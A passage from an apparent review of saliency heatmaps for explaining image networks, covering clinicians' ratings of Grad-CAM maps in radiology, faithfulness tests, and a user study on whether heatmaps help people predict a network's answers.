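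Poolpol and colleagues favour attention masking for transformers, separate rankings for maps with and without a target class, and a faithfulness test before anyone interprets a map clinically. Attention masking is a reasonable choice because it removes patches without filling them in. But a network trained on complete scans may still react oddly when patches are missing, and a wider spread of scores doesn't prove that the scores are right. The network was also correct on only 57% of the test scans. As they argue, a faithful map should describe a weak network as accurately as a strong one, but when a network's confidence starts low, it has less room to fall, which makes the curves harder to tell apart.

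### What doctors think of the maps

Some clinical studies collect opinions instead of markings. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (2024), 20 participants rated Grad-CAM's usefulness at least 3 out of 5, and six rated it lower. Some of those six worried that the maps could bias a reader or explain the prediction wrongly. Clinicians who reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a network that classifies chest X-rays, rated their plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. However, all 100 maps were for images that the network had classified correctly, so the rating doesn't show whether the maps would look implausible enough to warn a reader when the network is wrong.

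Such ratings can't detect when a map no longer reflects the network's behavior. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered chest X-rays in ways that experts had difficulty noticing. The accuracy of a commercial prototype fell by 8.6%, but its heatmaps did not change. A doctor who found the original map plausible would have found it just as plausible after the accuracy fell.

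Some researchers now report several kinds of evidence together. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* measured deletion, insertion, sensitivity to random weights and overlap with the lesion for 47 patients. It compared the share of the map inside each lesion with the lesion's share of the image, which is the score expected from an uninformative map. The paper cautions that good results would not prove that the maps show clinically meaningful structures.

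A more direct test is whether doctors make better decisions with the maps. Arun and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues on diabetic eye disease, in which showing doctors heatmaps along with the network's prediction brought no improvement over showing the prediction alone.

### Whether heatmaps help people predict a network

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested people's understanding of a network instead of asking them to report it. If people learn how a network works from a heatmap, they should be able to predict its answers for new images. The study recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed the attention and cooperation checks.

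Each participant studied five images with the network's predictions and then guessed its predictions for seven new ones, and did this three times. Most groups saw heatmaps from one of six methods while studying. One group saw none, and a control group saw maps of what tends to catch the human eye, which had nothing to do with the network. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests, because a map could give away the answer without teaching anything about the network. The score after $K$ training images is

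$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{share of correct guesses after training with heatmaps}}{\text{share of correct guesses after training without them}},$$

and a value above 1 means that the heatmaps helped.

In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that shape alone can't separate. The third used ResNet-50's predictions for two similar animals, the kit fox and the red fox, and half of those predictions were wrong. The table shows the scores over all three rounds, with an asterisk where the improvement was statistically significant.

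| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM raised the average share of correct guesses on huskies and wolves from 62% to 82%. On this task, a map had to reveal the background to help, so a benchmark that rewards overlap with the animal would have penalized what the participants needed. On the leaves, the plain gradient was among the best methods and Grad-CAM's improvement was not significant. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly on both tasks, and no method helped with the foxes. The evidence is weak for Colin and colleagues' suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because participants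 did slightly better on the leaves with the control map than with no map.

Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness to people with its deletion score, a measure of faithfulness, and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. Some of the methods that helped people least had some of the best deletion scores. With only six methods, a rank correlation on one task has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Deletion was also the only faithfulness metric it used, and deletion tends to favour sharp, scattered maps over smooth ones. On the husky task, the simplest maps, measured by compressed file size, were the most useful. The mismatch may therefore come from deletion's bias towards sharp, scattered maps and not from faithfulness itself.

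The participants were not experts and spent only five to eight minutes on the task. Colin and colleagues accept that experts might benefit from different maps. Doctors already know what a lesion looks like and may need less help interpreting a bright area.

Heatmaps may have failed on the foxes because they show which regions mattered to the network but not what it detected there. A map that marks a fox's ears doesn't reveal whether their shape, size or colour mattered. On huskies and wolves, seeing that the map marks snow is enough. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The similarity was high for every method on the foxes, and across the three tasks, maps tended to be less useful when the similarity was greater. Three tasks are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in how hard the network's errors were to predict.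 But if the missing information is the cause, even a perfectly faithful heatmap would not have helped on the foxes, and people would also need to be told what the network detects in a region.
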